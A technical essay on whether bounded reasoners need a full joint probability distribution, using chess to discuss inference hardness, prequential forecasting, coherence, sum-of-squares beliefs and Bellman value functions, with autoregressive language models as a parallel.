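Ken Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* takes Savage's retreat as a reason to look beyond Bayesian decision theory whenever people can't work through every contingency before acting. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy with a gambler's choice in a pure game of chance, and the analogy may or may not be convincing. On this view, we don't need a general guarantee for small worlds, but we have to defend each one we use. A two-move horizon is hard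 to defend when the point of a sacrifice appears on move six.

### Counting games, positions and plans

In 1950, Claude Shannon estimated the number of possible chess games. He assumed about 30 legal moves in each position, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves on each side gives 1,000<sup>40</sup>, or 10<sup>120</sup>. Assuming 35 legal moves instead gives 35<sup>80</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>123</sup>, for the same 80 single moves. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so nobody could store a table with a row for every game.

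There are far fewer positions than games, because many games pass through the same position. The computer scientist John Tromp estimated that there are about 4.8 × 10<sup>44</sup> legal chess positions. That is too many to list, so he drew random arrangements from a larger set that he could number and checked what share was legal.

There are far more plans than games. Under Savage's principle, a player chooses among complete policies, each of which specifies a move for every position that might arise. If White had only two options in each of the roughly 2.4 × 10<sup>44</sup> positions where it is White's turn, the number of policies would have about 7 × 10<sup>43</sup> digits.

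So nobody could have the explicit table that Yudkowsky says he lacks. A distribution implied by policies takes far less space, since a policy such as "every legal move is equally likely" fits on one line. Storage is then no problem, and the amount of computation needed depends on what the reasoner wants to know.

### Sampling, evaluating and conditioning

A rollout of a game with 40 moves a side takes 80 random draws. To find the probability of a given game of that length, you multiply the probabilities of its 80 moves. If each were 1/35, the product would be about 3 × 10<sup>−124</sup>. You could never expect to see that game by sampling, but you can calculate its probability in minutes.

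The chance that White wins is the sum of the probabilities of all the games White wins. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) describes a similar problem for language models, which produce text one word or word-piece at a time, with odds that depend on the text so far. To find the probability that a text of *T* words ends in "love", you have to sum over roughly *V*<sup>*T*</sup> texts, where *V* is the size of the vocabulary. If the words were independent of each other, you could read off the answer directly, but such a model would be bad at language.

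Conditioning on a late event runs into the same sum. Using the earlier notation, where *q*(*m* | *h*) is the probability of move *m* after history *h*, the odds on a move given that White goes on to win are

*q*(*m* | *h*, White wins) = *q*(*m* | *h*) × P(White wins | *h*, *m*) / P(White wins | *h*).

In the two-move game, White plays A with probability 0.7, wins 80% of the time after A, and wins 83% of the time overall. Given that White wins, the probability of A is 0.7 × 0.8 / 0.83, or about 0.67. In chess, each of those winning chances is a sum over a huge number of continuations, and you have to compute new ones at every move. Conditioning on an early event takes no extra computation. To get games in which White opened with the king's pawn, you play that move and sample the remaining moves.

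Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, explain that conditioning on many late events is manageable when a short summary of the past is enough to predict the future. For example, a pinball that bounces left or right at each of 80 rows of pins has 2<sup>80</sup> possible paths, or about 10<sup>24</sup>, but it can finish in only 81 places, and where it goes next depends only on where it is now. You can therefore find the probability of every finishing place by working down the board one row at a time, which takes about 3,300 small calculations.

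The same method works for chess players whose odds depend only on the position. All games that reach a position have the same winning chance from then on, so (leaving aside the rules about repeated positions) the work depends on the number of positions, around 10<sup>44</sup>, and not on the far larger number of games. The calculation is still infeasible. If a player takes account of the whole history, as RYK would have to do to follow a plan, the work depends on the number of games again.

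Language models are in the same situation because their probabilities for the next word depend on everything written so far. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) notes that the row-by-row method doesn't apply to them. Adding up the probabilities of only the most likely continuations gives a lower bound on the answer. For chess, that bound would usually be close to zero because any one full-length game is very improbable.

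### What the hardness proofs assume

A sum with 10<sup>120</sup> terms isn't necessarily hard to compute, as the pinball shows. To argue that a problem has no shortcut, computer scientists compare it with problems they believe have none. They usually use satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a list of yes/no variables makes a given logical formula true. Checking one setting is easy, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds a setting that works when one exists. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for satisfiability. It is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P") if a fast method for it would also give a fast way to count the settings that make a formula true, which is at least as difficult as deciding whether there are any.

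Pachet and Roy's proof uses a random process that tosses *m* fair coins and treats the results as settings of the *m* variables in a formula. If the settings make the formula true, the process stops; otherwise it writes one of two extra symbols, chosen at random, and then stops. Every step is easy to carry out, but the probability that the process stops straight after the coins equals the number of solutions divided by 2<sup>*m*</sup>. Anyone who could calculate that probability exactly could count the solutions, so the calculation is #P-hard.

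The same process shows that finding the most probable sequence is NP-hard. Each solution gives one sequence with probability 2<sup>−*m*</sup>, while the probability of each failed setting is split between two sequences that are half as likely. So if the formula has a solution, the most probable sequence contains one.

These results concern exact answers from methods that must work for every rule in a very broad class. They don't prove that the sum is hard to compute for any particular pair of chess policies, and they don't rule out good estimates. A hundred random runs of the coin process would estimate its stopping probability to within a few percentage points, and a hundred rollouts would do the same for RYK's chance of winning.

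Estimates become hard once you condition on evidence. Much of the research on this concerns Bayesian networks, which represent a joint distribution by giving each variable's probabilities given the values of a few others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby extended this to approximate inference in 1993. The artint.info textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* says it is NP-hard even to estimate a conditional probability with an error below 0.5, although always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5.

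For example, suppose someone tosses 100 coins, and a bell rings if the result solves a formula with 100 variables. The bell also rings by accident with probability 2<sup>−200</sup>. You hear it ring and want to know the probability that it was an accident. If the formula has a solution, the coins had at least a 2<sup>−100</sup> chance of landing on one, which is far more than 2<sup>−200</sup>, so the probability is almost 0. If the formula has no solution, the probability is exactly 1. Even a rough estimate of the probability would therefore be enough to determine whether the formula has a solution.

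The bell and the hardness proofs both rely on extreme probabilities. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, Dagum and Luby (1997) point out that approximation is NP-hard even with a single piece of evidence if the network may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. Their algorithm is for networks without such probabilities. According to the textbook, these are worst cases, and real problems often have structure that makes them easier.

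Dan Roth's *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* proved that counting solutions is intractable even when formulas are restricted to monotone ones, which contain no negations. Finding one solution to a monotone formula is trivial, since you can set every variable to true. In *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi found that several looser versions of the counting problem, which people had adopted hoping to make counting faster, can't be solved efficiently either.

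It can be hard even to tell whether any joint distribution fits a given set of probabilities. Probabilistic satisfiability is the problem of deciding this for a list of propositions, each with a probability. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a yes answer has a proof that is quick to check. Ordinary satisfiability is the special case in which every probability is 1.

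Perfect play in chess is a different problem. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to work out who wins on an *n*-by-*n* board grows exponentially with *n*. Their proof doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, unlike the practical conclusions people draw from NP-hardness. But the result is about chess generalized to boards of every size, so it doesn't establish how hard the problem is on the ordinary board, where the search is finite but far too long to complete.

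So the joint distribution and the logical omniscience that Yudkowsky says he lacks would call for different calculations. Someone with the joint distribution could add up the probabilities of all the games Kasparov wins, and rollouts estimate that total quite well. Someone logically omniscient would know the best move in every position, which rollouts can easily miss, as they did with the queen sacrifice.

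### Rare events

Sampling works well for estimating a player's chance of winning because wins aren't usually very rare. If an event has probability 10<sup>−6</sup>, there is a 37% chance that a million rollouts won't include it. It takes about three million rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about a hundred million to estimate its probability with a standard error of 10% of the true value.

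This also makes it hard to know when to stop sampling. A standard theorem gives the number of samples you need for a given relative accuracy, but that number depends on the probability you are trying to find. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, add that it is NP-hard even to determine whether the number is finite. It is finite only if the event is possible, so if a million runs produce no examples, you don't know whether to keep going.

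You can also condition on an event by sampling rollouts and keeping only those in which it happened. If RYK wins 5% of its games against the weak player, he needs about 2,000 rollouts to collect 100 wins, and he can then use the opening moves in those wins to estimate the odds on the opening given a win. By hand, he would have to give odds on RYK's moves about 80,000 times, but a computer with a copy of his odds could do this easily. He still wouldn't learn how Kasparov opens, again because RYK wins those games largely through the weak player's blunders.

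### From whole games back to single moves

The weak player's firmest belief is that Kasparov will win, which is a belief about the whole game. He could express it by giving every finished game a score, with 0 for games Kasparov loses and higher scores for those that look like a champion's wins. Dividing each score by their sum would turn the scores into probabilities, but he can't calculate that sum, even though he can score any game he is shown.

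He might also believe that his opponent follows one of a great many hidden plans, each giving different odds on the moves. He could easily sample a game by picking a plan at random and then picking moves according to its odds. To find the probability of a particular game, though, he would have to add up its probability under every plan. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, an overview by the Princeton machine-learning group LIPS, notes that under reasonable assumptions some distributions are easy to sample but have probabilities that no efficient algorithm can compute.

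| What the reasoner has | Drawing a game | Probability of a given game | Conditioning on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds on each move, given all earlier moves | easy | easy | hard in general |
| Odds on each move, given one of a few states | easy | easy | easy |
| Many hidden plans, with odds on moves under each | easy | hard in general | hard in general |
| A score for every finished game | hard in general | hard in general | easy (change the other games' scores to 0) |

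In principle, we can always convert scores for whole games into probabilities for single moves, and back. If the four trajectories in the two-move game have scores of 56, 14, 3 and 27, the two that begin with A total 70 out of 100, so A has a probability of 0.7. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that this correspondence is exact for language models. If we write scores as logarithms, the score for each next step is its immediate score plus the logarithm of the total weight of everything that could follow it.

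Blondel and colleagues estimate that, for sequences of up to *T* steps with *V* options at each step, converting step odds to whole-sequence scores takes about *V* × *T* operations. The reverse conversion takes about *V*<sup>*T*</sup>, because it requires totals over every continuation.

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves that in some cases no fast method can avoid those totals. Its example gives a score of 0 to every string except those that consist of a logical formula followed by one of its solutions. A string's score is easy to compute because checking a solution is quick. But computing the odds of the symbol after the formula requires finding how some solution begins, and therefore determining whether certain formulas have solutions at all. Similarly, a reader can check the printed answer to a chess problem much more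 easily than find its first move.

Lin and colleagues assume that no fast method solves satisfiability, even with a reasonably short list of hints prepared in advance for each length of formula. On that assumption, no compact, fast predictor could get the next-symbol odds even approximately right for all such strings, however much it was trained. A predictor could get them right with a lookup table, but the table would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the string.

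Blondel and colleagues are more optimistic about learning. They show that the best next-step predictor for a set of example sequences defines the same distribution as the best whole-sequence scorer, so a learner can get the right next-step probabilities from examples without computing the totals. This doesn't conflict with Lin and colleagues' proof, because it allows the predictor to be any function, however long it takes to compute. The right probabilities always exist, but a predictor that has to answer quickly may not be able to produce them.

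The limit also depends on the predictor answering immediately. Lin and colleagues show that a predictor becomes more powerful if it can write out intermediate work before its answer. But the probability of its final answer is then a sum over all the work that could have led to it, as with the hidden plans. A chess player who calculates variations before he moves is in a similar position. He may find a move that he thought unlikely at first glance, but he would struggle to say beforehand how likely he was to find it.

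## When do beliefs about single moves fit into one joint distribution?

If a forecaster assigns probabilities to the next move after every possible history, those probabilities can't conflict, however foolish they are. The chain rule multiplies them along each trajectory to give that trajectory's probability, and the results always add up to 1. This is because, among games that share every move but the last, the probabilities of that last move add up to 1, so the probabilities of these games add up to the probability of their shared history. Repeating this one move at a time leads back to the starting position, which has probability 1. No other joint distribution fits, because any distribution with the same next-move probabilities must give each trajectory the same product.

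Abraham De Moivre justified the multiplication in 1738 with a betting argument. *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief* (Shafer, 2010) restates it in terms of tickets. In the two-move game, a ticket that pays 1 if White plays A costs 0.70. Once White has played A, a ticket that pays 1 if Black replies X costs 0.80. You can buy 0.8 of a ticket on A for 0.56. If White plays A, you receive 0.80, which is just enough to buy a ticket on X. So 0.56 buys you a payment of 1 if the game goes A, X.

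Some processes never end, such as tossing a coin forever. Each infinite sequence of fair tosses has probability 0, so a list of these probabilities would be useless. Cassius Ionescu-Tulcea proved in 1949 that the odds for the next step after every finite history still determine exactly one distribution over infinite sequences. That distribution gives probabilities to events such as "heads comes up at least once".

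An onlooker's odds on the next move after every history can contain more information than his joint distribution over games. If he is certain that White will play A, his joint distribution gives probability 0 to every game that begins with B, so you can't use it to recover his odds on Black's reply to B.

### Odds only along the game that is played

A commentator usually gives odds on the next move, sees the move, and then gives odds on the one after. In a game with 80 moves, he gives 80 sets of odds and doesn't need to consider positions that don't arise.

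Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, called this way of studying forecasts "prequential", a contraction of "predictive" and "sequential". His prequential principle is that we should judge a forecaster only by the forecasts he issued and what then happened, and ignore the strategy, "if any" (*Prequential probability*, 2009), that he used to produce them. *Uncertainty measures* (2021) repeats an example from Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, in which a complicated computer program gives a probability of rain every evening. Its programmers keep changing it, and it uses information from outside the model. We can compare its forecasts with the weather even though nobody could work out what it would have forecast tonight if last Tuesday had been dry.

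Shafer and Vovk test forecasts by betting. On each round the forecaster announces a probability *p* for some event, and this becomes the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. An opponent called Skeptic then buys *s* tickets, or sells them if *s* is negative. Let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Skeptic's capital changes from *K* to

*K* + *s* × (*y* − *p*).

Suppose the forecaster gives a probability that Kasparov's next move will be a capture. Skeptic starts with capital of 1 and thinks the forecasts are too low.

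| Round | Forecast | Tickets Skeptic buys | Capture? | Skeptic's capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 | yes | 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | no | 2.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 4 | yes | 1.6 + 4 × 0.9 = 5.2 |

Skeptic must never risk more than he has, so he can buy at most *K*/*p* tickets or sell at most *K*/(1 − *p*). (Shafer's working paper prints these two denominators the wrong way round, which would let Skeptic go bankrupt.)

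If the forecasts were right, Skeptic would have at most a 1 in 5.2 chance, or about 19%, of multiplying his money by 5.2 or more, so doing so is only weak evidence against the forecaster. Multiplying it by 100 would be strong evidence, since the chance would be at most 1%. The general rule, which Shafer calls Ville's principle after the mathematician Jean Ville, is that if the forecasts are good, no betting strategy will multiply the money it risks by a large factor.

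The forecaster gave three probabilities. To cover every possible history, he would have needed seven: one for the first round, two for the second and four for the third. He chose 0.5 for round 2 after seeing a capture in round 1, and never had to decide what he would have chosen if there had been no capture. Shafer remarks that such a forecaster "need not have a joint probability distribution". Skeptic can still check the forecaster's calibration, using a safe strategy that makes Skeptic very rich unless the frequency of captures comes close to the average forecast.

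A forecaster may be able to pass such tests without knowing any chess. Vovk and Shafer show in *Defensive forecasting* that if Skeptic's bet varies continuously with the price, the forecaster can always stop him from making money. The forecaster looks for a price at which Skeptic wouldn't trade. If there isn't one, Skeptic either buys at every price or sells at every price, since a continuous bet can't change from buying to selling without passing through zero. If he always buys, the forecaster announces a probability of 1, and Skeptic pays 1 for tickets that can't be worth more. If he always sells, the forecaster announces 0, and Skeptic gets nothing for his tickets.

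This doesn't work if Skeptic's bets can jump as the price changes. Suppose he buys one ticket when the price is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise. If an adversary makes the event happen when Skeptic buys and prevents it when he sells, Skeptic gains at least 0.5 every round, whatever the forecaster does.

The three forecasts in the table fit some joint distribution, because we can fill in the other four numbers however we like. A conflict is possible only if the forecaster has further beliefs, such as a probability for the result. According to *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025), good prequential calibration alone doesn't guarantee that the forecasts come from a coherent joint distribution.

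To exploit such a conflict, a bettor would need the odds for histories that might never arise. The onlooker in the two-move game gives White only a 0.4 probability of winning, although his odds on the moves imply 0.83. A bettor buys from him a ticket on White for 0.40 and 0.1 of a ticket on A for 0.07. The bettor then sells him a ticket on X for 0.80 if White plays A, or a ticket on Y for 0.90 if White plays B.

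| Trajectory | Ticket on White | 0.1 ticket on A | Ticket sold on Black's reply | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then X | +0.60 | +0.03 | −0.20 | 0.43 |
| A, then Y | −0.40 | +0.03 | +0.80 | 0.43 |
| B, then X | −0.40 | −0.07 | +0.90 | 0.43 |
| B, then Y | +0.60 | −0.07 | −0.10 | 0.43 |

The profit is always the gap between 0.83 and 0.40. To guarantee it, the bettor must know before the game that White's winning chances will be 0.8 after A and 0.9 after B, because he uses the difference between them to decide how much to bet on A. If the onlooker won't give odds until a position arises, the bettor may still profit, but he can't guarantee it.

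In chess, the bettor would need the winning chances that the weak player's odds imply after every legal move. He could estimate them with rollouts, but then his bets would only roughly cancel out, leaving him with some risk. So a weak player whose beliefs conflict isn't easy to exploit, even for a bettor who knows all of the player's odds.

### Beliefs about overlapping groups of moves

People also have beliefs that don't follow the order of play. Suppose an onlooker considers three future moves by the same player, each of which will go either kingside or queenside. He gives a probability of 0.8 that the first and second moves will go to different sides, and the same probability for the second and third moves and for the first and third.

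Each of these beliefs is coherent, because for each pair of moves he can give 0.4 to kingside then queenside, 0.4 to queenside then kingside, 0.1 to both kingside, and 0.1 to both queenside. The distributions for different pairs are also consistent about single moves, since each move is kingside with probability 0.5.

But no joint distribution over the three moves fits all three beliefs. There are only two sides, so at least two of the moves must go to the same side, and at most two of the three pairs can differ. The average number of pairs that differ is therefore at most 2, but the onlooker's probabilities add up to 2.4. If he buys a ticket on each pair at his own prices, he pays 2.40 and gets back at most 2. The highest probability of differing that he could coherently give each pair is 2/3.

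In mathematics, the marginal problem is to determine whether given beliefs about groups of variables fit one joint distribution. *On random classical marginal problems with applications to quantum information theory* (2024) contains a similar example with three pairs. In *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, Atserias and Kolaitis (2020) compare beliefs that don't fit together to M. C. Escher's *Waterfall*, a picture in which every part looks possible but the whole isn't. They also mention Bell's theorem in quantum mechanics, which involves measurement statistics that agree wherever they overlap but fit no joint distribution.

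The difficulty goes away if the onlooker drops his belief about the first and third moves. He can then join the remaining two beliefs at the second move, which they share. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the three moves,

P(*a*, *b*, *c*) = P(*a*, *b*) × P(*b*, *c*) / P(*b*).

In this distribution the first and third moves differ with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Across all joint distributions that fit the two beliefs, this probability ranges from 0 to 0.4. Atserias and Kolaitis show that the joined distribution has the highest entropy of these, so it adds no connection between the moves beyond what the onlooker believes.

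N. N. Vorob'ev stated the general condition in 1959 and proved it in 1962, according to *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021). The condition is that the groups can be listed in an order where the variables each group shares with the earlier groups all belong to a single earlier group. If such an order exists, beliefs that agree wherever the groups overlap always fit some joint distribution. *Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals* (2016) proves this by joining on one group at a time, as in the formula above. If no such order exists, some beliefs agree on every overlap and still fit no joint distribution.

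The three pairs fail the condition because whichever pair comes last shares one move with each of the other two, and neither of those contains both shared moves. Beliefs about the three pairs can still be coherent. For example, a joint distribution would exist if the onlooker gave each pair 0.6.

Odds after every history meet the condition because the groups are the first move, the first two moves, and so on, each containing the one before. Beliefs about each move together with the two moves before it also meet the condition. If a commentator thinks only about short stretches of play, his beliefs therefore fit into one joint distribution as long as they agree where the stretches overlap. They may no longer fit if he adds a belief that connects the beginning of the game to the end.

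### Beliefs about only a few events

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought that people need only assess the events they care about. A person can give probabilities to any collection of events, however incomplete, and the probabilities are coherent if no combination of bets priced at them is certain to lose money. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) states de Finetti's fundamental theorem this way: the probabilities are coherent if and only if they extend to a probability for all the events. There are usually many ways to extend them, and the person doesn't have to choose one.

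Suppose an onlooker gives 0.6 to *A*, that Kasparov will castle kingside, and 0.7 to *B*, that the players will exchange queens before move 30. He has no opinion about the probability of both. The possibilities have four unknown probabilities:

| | *B* happens | *B* doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| *A* happens | *w* | *x* |
| *A* doesn't happen | *y* | *z* |

None of these can be negative, and they must satisfy

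*w* + *x* + *y* + *z* = 1, *w* + *x* = 0.6, *w* + *y* = 0.7.

The bounds on the probability of both events are the smallest and largest possible values of *w*. Finding them is a linear program, a problem of minimising or maximising a sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. We can solve this one by hand. The equations give *x* = 0.6 − *w*, *y* = 0.7 − *w* and *z* = *w* − 0.3. Since *z* can't be negative, *w* is at least 0.3, and since *x* can't be negative, *w* is at most 0.6.

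In the theory of imprecise probability, 0.3 is the lower probability that both events happen. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009) states that a coherent lower value is the lowest value that any distribution in some set gives. The onlooker could pay up to 0.30 for a ticket on both events happening, sell one for 0.60 or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between.

The bounds are narrow when one of the events is almost certain. If he assigns probability 0.99 to Kasparov winning and 0.4 to Kasparov opening with the king's pawn, the probability of both lies between 0.39 and 0.40. The bounds are nearly useless for long sequences. If he thinks each of forty moves has a 0.95 probability of being sound, the probability that all forty are sound could be anything from 0 to 0.95, and would be about 0.13 if the moves were independent.

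The linear program also grows quickly, with up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> unknowns for *n* yes/no events. Ten events can require 1,024 unknowns, and eighty can require about 10<sup>24</sup>. The number of equations grows much more slowly, by one for each probability he assesses. If the equations have a solution, they have one with at most as many positive unknowns as equations. In the example, *w* = 0.3, *x* = 0.3, *y* = 0.4 and *z* = 0 is such a solution. This is why someone can quickly check a proof that a list of probabilities is coherent, as in the NP-completeness result for probabilistic satisfiability. Finding which few of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possibilities to use is hard.

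The onlooker also has to know which combinations are possible. Suppose *A* implies *B*, but only through a long argument that he hasn't worked out. Then *A* can't happen without *B*, so *x* is 0 and the probability of both is exactly 0.6. But the onlooker would still calculate a range from 0.3 to 0.6. De Finetti lets people have no opinion about most events, but requires them to respect the logical relations among the events they do assess. Philosophers dispute whether this requirement is reasonable.

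### Beliefs that pass every simple test

One can check beliefs with a limited set of algebraic tests, as the sum-of-squares method in optimisation does, instead of checking them against every possible combination of moves.

Take the three moves again, and let *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> each be 1 for kingside and −1 for queenside. The product of two moves is 1 if they match and −1 if they differ. If each pair differs with probability *r*, each product has an average of 1 − 2*r*. The square of a number is never negative, so its average can't be negative either. The square of *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub> has an average of

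3 + 6 × (1 − 2*r*) = 9 − 12*r*.

When *r* is 0.8, this is −0.6, so the onlooker's beliefs fail the test. When *r* is 0.75, it is 0. A value of 0.75 passes every test that squares an expression in which no moves are multiplied together, even though the highest coherent value is 2/3. A test that does multiply moves together rules it out. The square of 1 + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> has an average of 16 − 24*r*, which is −2 when *r* is 0.75 and 0 when *r* is 2/3.

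A pseudo-distribution of degree *d* gives an average to every expression in which at most *d* variables are multiplied together. The averages must add up correctly and satisfy the constraints of the problem, and the average of a square must not be negative. Every real distribution gives such averages, but a pseudo-distribution may not match any real distribution, as with the three beliefs of 0.75. Raising *d* adds tests, and the time needed grows roughly as *n*<sup>*d*</sup> for *n* variables.

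In *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem*, Barak, Hopkins and colleagues (2016) interpret these numbers as the beliefs of an observer with limited computation. A clique is a group of people who all know each other. Imagine a million people, where a coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. The largest clique that arises by chance will have at most about 40 members. Someone then secretly picks 500 people and introduces them all to one another, and you have to find them from the full list of who knows whom.

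The list almost certainly determines who belongs to the group, so a logically omniscient observer would give each person a probability of 0 or 1. An observer who can't do the search could reasonably give everyone a probability of 500 in a million, or 0.0005. This is calibrated, because on average it matches the true proportion. He could then do better by giving higher probabilities to people with more acquaintances.

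The observer can't tell a list with a hidden group from an ordinary random one, so he should have beliefs about a hidden group even when there isn't one. Barak and colleagues require that, for every simple expression involving both the acquaintances and the hidden group, these beliefs, averaged over ordinary random lists, match the true average for lists with a hidden group. They call this condition pseudo-calibration. It almost completely determines the numbers. It also makes them reflect weak evidence, so that learning that one person isn't in the group slightly lowers the probability that each of his acquaintances is.

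They proved that for group sizes up to a little below the square root of *n*, the resulting numbers nearly always form a pseudo-distribution when the lists are random. Yet those lists almost never contain a clique anywhere near that large. The probabilities are therefore about a group that doesn't exist, and Barak titled an essay on the subject *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?*

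This interpretation is limited because, as Barak and colleagues note, these probabilities reflect only the inferences available in one restricted proof system, and a bounded observer may be able to make others. A bookmaker could still beat someone who gave 0.75 to each of the three pairs by selling him tickets for a total of 2.25, but only if the bookmaker noticed that at most two of the tickets can pay.

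### Predicting the same things in a different order

A coherent reasoner gets the same joint distribution whether he predicts *x* first or *y* first. This is Bayes' theorem: P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*). *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the order can matter when computation is limited.

One example is a pair of prime numbers and their product. Anyone who sees two large primes can predict the product by multiplying them. Someone who sees the product first has to factor it to predict the primes, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for large numbers.

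The proof uses a one-way permutation, a rule that rearranges all the strings of *n* bits and is easy to apply but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers believe such rules exist but haven't proved it. Suppose *x* is a random string and *y* is the string the rule turns it into. An observer who predicts *x* first gives it probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup> and then predicts *y* with certainty, so the pair gets 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. If he predicts *y* first, he also gives it 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, but then he can only guess at *x*, and on average his chance of being right is negligible. So he gives the same pair two different probabilities, and for at least one *x* the ratio between them exceeds any fixed power of *n* once *n* is large enough.

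The chain rule gives a valid joint distribution for each order. The observer's beliefs are incoherent because the two distributions differ, and he can't make his beliefs coherent without reversing the rule.

Yudkowsky's forecasts for Kasparov also depend on whether he starts from the moves or the result. The comparison is loose, because nobody has shown that chess contains a one-way permutation, and he predicts the moves poorly in either order.

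Finzi and colleagues also tested the effect of order on real chess games. They trained transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, on games from the website Lichess. One version of the data gave each game's moves followed by the final position, and the other gave the final position first. Working out the final position from the moves only requires tracking the pieces, but reconstructing the moves from the position is much harder.

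Both versions contain the same information, so a coherent predictor would get the same total score on each. With enough computing power for training, the networks predicted worse when the position came first, but by the researchers' estimate they also learned more about the structure of the games. With little computing power, the difference disappeared. Finzi and colleagues suggest that networks in small training runs learn only surface patterns, which are the same in both orders.

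## Does choosing well require probabilities for whole plans?

An agent can often choose well with much less than a joint distribution over trajectories. If its goal is a sum of rewards collected along the way, it only needs to know how likely each state and action is at each step. A state is the situation in which the agent acts, such as a chess position.

Suppose a spectator pays a player $1 for every capture in a game of 80 moves, and each move has a 0.2 probability of being a capture. The expected payment is 80 × 0.2 = $16. Captures tend to come in pairs, because a player who loses a piece often takes one back. This doesn't change the expected payment, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms depend on each other.

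To derive this for any policy, let P(*t*) be the probability of a trajectory *t*, which passes through states *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>n</sub> with actions *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>n</sub>. Let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. The expected total is

Σ<sub>*t*</sub> P(*t*) × [*r*(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *r*(*s*<sub>n</sub>, *a*<sub>n</sub>)].

Now consider a single step *k*. All the trajectories in which the agent takes action *a* in state *s* at that step earn the same reward there, so we can add up their probabilities first. The result is a marginal probability, P<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*, *a*), and the expected total becomes

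Σ<sub>*k*</sub> Σ<sub>*s*,*a*</sub> P<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*, *a*) × *r*(*s*, *a*).

Adding P<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*, *a*) over all steps gives the expected number of times the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Two policies with the same expected counts are equally good, even if they produce very different trajectories.

Winning at chess is a goal of this kind, with a reward of 1 for reaching a won game and 0 otherwise. Yet in the two-move game, the marginals of the two moves didn't determine White's chance of winning, because Black's reply X wins for White after A but not after B. The state at Black's turn therefore has to include White's move, and the marginal probabilities of each combination of that state and Black's reply are the four trajectory probabilities. Marginals take less work than a joint distribution only when many histories lead to the same state.

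### Value functions

In the 1950s, the American mathematician Richard Bellman showed how to find the best policy without going through the trajectories. Let *V*(*s*) be the expected total reward from state *s* onwards if the agent acts as well as possible. The function *V* is called a value function, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

*V*(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s′*) ].

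Here P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. You start at the end, where there is no more reward to collect, and work backwards. When you reach a state, you already know the value of every state that can follow it, so you don't have to look at the trajectories beyond them.

In the two-move game, if Black replies according to the onlooker's odds, White's chance of winning is 0.8 after A and 0.9 after B, so White should play B. To evaluate a given policy, you average over White's moves instead of taking the maximum. If White plays A with probability 0.7, the average is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.83, the same as the sum over trajectories.

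In longer problems, the Bellman equation greatly reduces the computation. With 10 states, 3 actions and 20 steps, there are 30<sup>20</sup> possible sequences of states and actions, or about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup>. Solving the equation requires 20 × 10 × 3 = 600 action values, each an average over 10 possible next states, which takes about 6,000 multiplications.

The method assumes that the state includes everything about the past that affects what happens next. In the earlier example of an opponent who may be a master or a beginner, the chess position isn't enough, because his past moves reveal which he is. You can fix this by including in the state whether he has already found a good move. Using the whole history as the state always works, but then the method saves no work.

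The method also assumes that the probabilities are right. If the weak chess player put his odds for Kasparov's moves into the Bellman equation, he would get the best policy against RYK. That policy might involve sacrificing a rook for an attack that RYK usually fails to stop, but Kasparov would take the rook and win.

### When the average isn't enough

Suppose you have two envelopes, each of which contains $1 or nothing with equal chance. Their contents may be independent or always identical.

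| | Independent | Identical |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | $1 | $1 |
| Variance of the total | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance of at least $1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Chance of $2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

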